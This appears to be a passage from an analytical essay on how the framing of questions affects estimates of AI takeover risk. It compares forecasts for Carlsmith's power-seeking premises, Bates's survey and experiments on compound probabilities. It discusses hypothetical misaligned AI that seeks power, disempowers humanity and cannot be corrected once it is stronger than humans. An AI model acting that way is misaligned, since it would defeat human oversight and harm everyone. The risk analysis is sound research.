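Critics can also accuse pessimists of multiplying too many stages. The blogger Zack Davis does so in *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and a doubter called Simplicia. Doomimir argues that developers can correct a misaligned AI while it is weaker than humans, but not once it is stronger. Two dozen things might change between those periods, he says. People may foresee most of them, but some of their solutions will fail the first time, and humans survive only if none of those failures is fatal.

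Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If the true chance of success were 90%, somebody could still divide success into 24 parts, give each a generous-sounding 95%, and arrive at 29%. Each part would need about 99.6% to get back to 90%. She compares this to an argument that a program could never make attractive pictures, because it would have to learn separately about hands, birds, colours and composition. Such programs exist because the problems aren't independent. Doomimir calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it, and Simplicia ends by asking the audience.

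One reader repeated the point that the chain rule is exact, and blamed optional stages and weak conditioning instead. Another imagined a jar of jelly beans that are either all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue ones in a row is one in three, since the first bean determines the colour of the rest. Alignment would be like this if one fact, such as whether training carries over well to new situations, decided all 24 problems. But Simplicia only assumes her 90% for the sake of the example, so her argument shows that Doomimir's chain could be misleading without establishing that it is.

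A better reply for the pessimist is that early image generators drew badly, but their bad pictures did no harm and developers could improve them. Being able to try again helps developers just as it would help an AI with a long plan. If each attempt at a problem has a 95% chance of success, and developers notice every failure and get a second attempt, the chance of solving all 24 problems rises from 29% to 94%. Doomimir's conclusion therefore depends less on the number of problems than on his claim that people can't correct mistakes once AI is stronger than they are.

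One reader suggested looking at when developers fix problems in weaker systems. If they fix each problem only after it appears, they are probably not good at preventing problems, which they would have to do if the next failure were fatal. A record of preventing minor problems would be more encouraging.

Another reader questioned whether the second period has to arrive. Better control could keep raising the level of ability at which a misaligned AI becomes dangerous, so an AI strong enough to defeat today's defences would be too weak to defeat later ones. That would remove the single critical attempt, but only if the defences stayed ahead every time, so survival would still depend on a series of steps all succeeding.

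### Final failures, many developers and long periods

Whether human survival needs everything to go right depends partly on how many failures are permanent. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) distinguishes existential risks from ordinary ones by their permanence, since even one permanent failure is intolerable. But a single developer's loss of control over a single AI need not be permanent. Suppose five developers each have a 4% chance every year of losing control of a powerful system. If every such loss is permanent, the risk of catastrophe is about 18% a year. If people recover from nine losses in ten, it is about 2%.

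More developers usually means more chances for a final failure, as in Lifland's argument. In Dung's scenario of rival AI systems, however, having more systems can protect humanity, but only if they restrain each other. Cappelen and colleagues consider a simple model in which aligned and misaligned systems bargain over resources, so that humanity is sure of a share instead of depending entirely on one AI. They warn that the systems might fight instead, that the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and that aligned systems might be weaker because safety requires trade-offs.

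The length of the period matters less if the danger can end. Soares hopes somebody will use a safe AI for what he calls a pivotal action, one that stops any other AI from destroying the world. An effective international agreement might do the same. The table uses a constant 2% annual risk of catastrophe and shows what happens if there is also a 4% annual chance of reaching lasting safety.

| Chance per year of reaching lasting safety | Catastrophe within 20 years | Catastrophe within 200 years |
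|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 98% |
| 4% | 24% | 33% |

Without a way to make safety last, humanity has to avoid catastrophe every year, and even a small yearly risk becomes a near-certainty over a few centuries. If there is such a way, the long-run risk depends on whether lasting safety or catastrophe comes first. Here lasting safety is twice as likely as catastrophe in any given year, so humanity has a two in three chance of reaching it. If every loss of control were final, as in the 18% case, that chance would be less than one in five.

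## How much the choice of framing changes risk estimates

When Soares estimated the same risk twice, he got 77% when he split it into three stages and 69% when he split it into six. Comparisons like this are the most direct evidence of how framing affects estimates, because the person's beliefs stay roughly the same while the form of the question changes. Only a few such comparisons exist for AI risk, and most show small differences.

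### People who answered in two forms

Lifland multiplied his probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises and got 30%, but he put the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40%. The difference is the risk that the six premises leave out. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive to deploy, which premise 3 excludes. The broader figure would also cover disasters in which people misuse AI.

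The gap is larger for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's collection of responses to his report. Kokotajlo was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have raised his overall figure to allow for it.

In the largest comparison, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), a health economist surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six stages adapted from Carlsmith's. They also directly estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AGI, assuming that somebody builds an AGI.

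| Who answered | Product of six stages | Other answer | Form of the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77% | Three stages |
| Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | Any AI-caused catastrophe |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | Overall estimate |
| Bates's 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% | Direct question |
| The 14 experts among them | 29.6% | 39.1% | Direct question |

The six-stage product is the lower figure in every row, as critics of staged estimates would expect, but the other figure is at most 1.5 times as high. A factor of 1.5 would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 7.5%.

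These comparisons could understate the effect of framing, because anyone who sees both forms of the question can adjust one answer to fit the other, and Bates's respondents answered both in the same survey. The comparisons could also overstate it if the direct question covers routes that the six stages exclude.

### The same chain with very different answers

People who use the same chain disagree far more than this. The table lists reviewers of the Carlsmith report, most of them philosophers, AI researchers or forecasters, with Carlsmith's figures for comparison. Soares's numbers are quick estimates from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

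| Reviewer | 1. Systems possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
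| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | not given | 1.7% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
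| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace's product covers only the first five premises. Another anonymous reviewer, a computer scientist, left out premise 3 and put the overall risk below 0.001%.

Soares's final probability is more than three million times Thorstad's. Both multiplied probabilities along the same chain of premises, so the choice of chain can't explain the difference. Thorstad's result is low mostly because of two premises, disempowerment and the difficulty of alignment, which together reduce it by a factor of 200,000.

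Thorstad is an extreme case, and Soares's numbers were off the cuff, so the other eight reviewers with a complete set of answers give a better idea of where people usually disagree. Each reviewer's total is the product of their probabilities for the premises, and its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The spread in the totals, measured on a logarithmic scale, therefore divides exactly into a share for each premise. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for about 25% of the spread each, the timing of the technology for 20%, trillion-dollar damage for 17%, whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe for 11%, and incentives for only 2%.

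The eight reviewers' answers are also correlated. Those who think dangerous systems will arrive by 2070 (premise 1) tend to think that alignment is hard (premise 3) and that AI would succeed in disempowering people (premise 5). On the same logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, the correlation is 0.93 between premises 1 and 5, 0.81 between premises 1 and 3, and 0.74 between premises 3 and 5. As a result, the variance of the totals is about twice what it would be if answers to different premises were unrelated.

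Eight people are too few to estimate a correlation well. The 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.95. The pattern also doesn't extend to every premise, since seven of the 15 pairs have a negative correlation. The pattern may also come from a few hunches that shaped all the answers, as aront warned about a similar pattern in the reviews.

Evidence can change these estimates more than how the question is framed. Wallace gave only a 10% chance to premise 1, that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, and AI progress since then has made a figure that low hard to defend. If premise 1 were certain and his other answers stayed the same, his total would rise from about 2% to 17%. Aschenbrenner's would rise from 0.5% to 2%.

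### The superforecasters' answers

*Superforecasters* are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how the company Good Judgment asked a panel of them to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. At first, 21 forecasters worked alone. They then discussed their answers on a shared platform, other superforecasters joined, and everyone could revise their answers one last time in May 2023.

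| | Carlsmith | Panel working alone, September 2022 (median) | Panel after discussion, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
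| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final panel was more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Its probabilities for them multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. It was much less worried about the last three, putting the chance that they are all true, given the first three, at 0.5%, while Carlsmith put it at 25%. He doubted that he should defer to the panel on premise 6, because whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question. Without that premise, the panel's product is 0.5% and his is 5.4%, so their estimates of takeover itself still differ by about a factor of ten.

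In the panel's first round, the product of the premises' probabilities was three times the overall estimate. In the final round, the chain of premises was the same, but the overall estimate was five times the product. The final gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes an outcome seem too unlikely, but that fallacy doesn't explain the first-round gap, which was in the opposite direction.

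Medians can differ in this way even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two stages. One gives 40% and 90%, another gives 90% and 40%, and the third gives 40% for both. The median for each stage is 40%, and those medians multiply to 16%. But two of the three people have an overall estimate of 36%, so the median overall estimate is 36%. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median overall estimate. If the answers are 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 50% and 50%, the medians multiply to 25% but the median overall estimate is 9%.

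The individual answers from the first round don't have this problem. Of the 17 forecasters whose figures can be compared, 13 gave an overall estimate equal to the product of their probabilities for the premises, allowing for rounding. They may have calculated the overall estimate by multiplying those probabilities, in which case it doesn't test the method. Three of the other four gave an overall estimate above their product: 5% against 2.8%, 15% against 0.4%, and 5% against 0.007%. The fourth gave 12% against a product of 16%.

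The last of the three upward gaps is a factor of about 700, which is hard to explain by a little too much caution at each stage. That forecaster may have had a different event in mind when giving the overall figure, or may have expected catastrophe to come mostly by other routes.

Good Judgment asked forecasters about the multiple-stage fallacy. They had to say whether the product of their probabilities for the six premises differed significantly from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's summary doesn't tally the replies. Judging by their numbers, most forecasters apparently saw no need for a large correction, but a direct estimate isn't independent when the forecaster has just worked through the six premises.

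### Different dates and definitions

Another of the panel's answers seems to show a large effect of framing. The panel gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 from losing control of AGI. That is six times the panel's overall estimate for Carlsmith's premises and about 30 times the product of its estimates for each premise.

The comparison is mostly unfair because the 6% assumes that somebody builds AGI, which the panel thought only 40% likely by 2070. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. This figure covers catastrophes up to 2200, while Carlsmith's premises stop at 2070. The question behind the 6% also doesn't require all six of Carlsmith's premises to hold. These differences could easily explain the remaining gap between 1% and 2.4%.

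Risk estimates also depend on how the technology is defined. The panel put the chance of systems with Carlsmith's three properties by 2070 at 80%, and of AGI at 40%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in the separate Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, under a definition centred on cheap AI that could replace human labour. These estimates can all be consistent, because a system can be good at planning and at some powerful tasks without being able to do almost every job cheaply. Carlsmith wasn't sure that the definitions justified so large a gap between the panel's two figures.

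The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical of the risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups disagreed less about longer periods, so the gap between them depends heavily on the date in the question. The questions that would most change the worried group's minds were mostly about alignment, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and evidence of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

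### Four estimates from one survey

Bates's survey shows how much the method of combining answers can change an estimate. The 18.7% comes from averaging the respondents' answers for each stage and multiplying the six averages. Respondents disagreed a great deal about some stages, and Bates thought that averaging first hid this.

Bates borrowed an alternative method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six stages, then multiplies the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the simulated worlds, and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The headline average was 1.6%.

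A low answer changes a product of probabilities much more than a high one does. If a typical answer is 60%, replacing it with 10% divides the total by six, while replacing it with 100% raises the total by only two thirds. One very low answer is therefore enough to put a simulated world in the low-risk group, and no high answer later in the chain can make up for it.

| Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
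| Average the direct answers | 23.2% |
| Average each stage, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each stage in the ordinary way, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Simulate chains, then average their odds | 1.6% |

The first two rows and the last use the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product. Compared with an ordinary average, this gives more weight to answers very close to 0% or 100%.

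Asking about six stages instead of the whole event lowered the estimate from 23.2% to 18.7%. Averaging the same survey answers with a different method lowered it further, to 1.6%, a factor of about 12.

In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI risk*, readers objected to the headline figure of 1.6%. One pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. If Bates's simulation is right about how likely those worlds are, they alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total risk, which is more than the headline figure. Another reader described a coin toss that decides which of two biased coins you toss next. If one coin lands heads 49% of the time and the other 1%, the overall chance of heads is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

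That objection is correct if the question is how likely the catastrophe is. The ordinary average across Bates's simulated worlds is 9.65%. Bates preferred the geometric mean but thought the more useful point, which the argument about averages missed, was that low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different policies. A homeowner whose wiring gives the house either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year should find out which before buying insurance based on the average. But the survey can't show whether the respondents' disagreement corresponds to different possible worlds or only means that some of them are wrong.

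The simulation also treats the answers to different stages as independent, and Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The survey gives some evidence of correlation. Ten of the 42 respondents gave a total of 19 probabilities below 10%, and five of the ten gave more than one. If all 19 were answers to the six stages, 24% of respondents had such a low number in their own chain, but at least 37% of the simulated chains would contain one. Mixing different people's answers spreads the low numbers over more chains, which makes low-risk worlds look more common than the respondents' own answers imply.

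If people who think one stage is likely also tend to think the others are likely, the ordinary average should be higher too, just as a hidden factor raises an AI's chance of completing several steps.

Another reader thought the survey was biased toward a low estimate because it asked only about a chain of steps. Some respondents will always commit the multiple-stage fallacy, and Bates's method gives their low totals a lot of influence. The reader expected a survey about alternative routes to produce much higher risks, but thought it would be just as misleading. Bates replied that Carlsmith's was the only suitable model anyone had published, and that people who believe in many routes should publish their own models with probabilities. That reply is reasonable, but the shortage of rival models is a reason to be less confident in the survey's result.

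Bates later changed the model's structure so that a solution to alignment and an AI catastrophe could arrive in either order, with uncertain timing. This reduced the estimated risk by about a third. So a more flexible model doesn't necessarily give a higher estimate, though this one added a way to survive rather than a new route to takeover.

### Experiments on chains and lists

Psychologists have studied the same kinds of judgement in controlled experiments, usually with events whose probabilities are known or easy to check. They have found both overestimates and underestimates.

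In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Most people preferred a bet on drawing seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, which has a 48% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

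People seem to start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little for how many events are involved. Someone who judges a takeover plan as a whole may therefore overestimate the chance that every step in a chain of likely steps succeeds, and underestimate the chance that at least one of a set of unlikely routes does. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages, as Carlsmith did, avoids this error, but the estimate for each stage can still be wrong.

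Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that detail can mislead experts too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second can't be more likely than the first, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47% and the first group's was 0.14%. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations that they might not otherwise have thought of.

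Leaving routes out of a list can lower an estimate instead. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six specific groups of causes, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh branch for all other problems. People who saw it assigned 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch. Others saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". To match the first group's answers, they should have assigned 46.8% of failures to that branch, but they assigned only 14%. When the researchers removed the other three groups instead, people assigned 22.7% to the branch, when they should have assigned 61.1%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

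This matters for any estimate that has a single entry for "anything else". People who overlook a faulty ignition are unlikely to allow enough for a kind of AI takeover that nobody has described, or for a way for humanity to survive that isn't on the list.

Longer lists can have the opposite problem. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked 120 Stanford students how likely various causes were for a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

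The true shares were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural causes, so listing the parts made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate. A list of takeover routes may likewise raise people's estimates whether or not they were too low. But a list can also have the opposite effect. In Redden and Frederick's experiments, listing subcases often made an event seem less likely.

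The effects in these experiments are mostly larger than in the first comparisons of AI estimates. Listing the parts raised the students' totals by factors of 1.3 and 1.7, and the average estimate for the more detailed Soviet scenario was 3.4 times that for the simpler one. An error by a factor of 3.4 would turn 5% into 17%, so framing could matter a lot for policy, but an error of that size would explain very little of the difference between Soares's and Thorstad's estimates.

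### Whether breaking a question into parts makes answers more accurate

Forecasters often recommend splitting a hard question into easier ones, and some experiments support this advice. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found in 1975 that people estimated unfamiliar quantities more accurately when they estimated the parts and combined them. But Max Henrion and colleagues (1993) asked people for ranges of uncertainty as well as best guesses, and found no clear benefit from splitting the question.

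These studies used quantities whose true values the researchers could look up. A person who has no idea of a total may know something about its parts, and errors in the parts may partly cancel out. Splitting up an estimate helps less when the same hunch affects every part, as it seems to for some of Carlsmith's reviewers, or when nobody has good evidence about the parts. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks little empirical evidence supports any probability of AI catastrophe. His *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) recommends that analysts also describe uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability. Grossi similarly separates risk from uncertainty when discussing the limits of models that multiply layers of protection.

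Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would measure how framing affects takeover estimates. It would randomly assign similar forecasters to different forms of one question, with the same definition of takeover and the same date. One group would estimate the probability directly, another would multiply the probabilities of the steps in a chain such as Carlsmith's, a third would combine the probabilities of a list of routes, and a fourth would estimate the probabilities of the conditions for human survival. No group would see the other forms before answering.

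Even this would show only how far the answers differ. To learn which form is most accurate, researchers would also need the kind of track record that Kaufman and Yudkowsky lacked, and they would have to argue that it applies to an unprecedented event.
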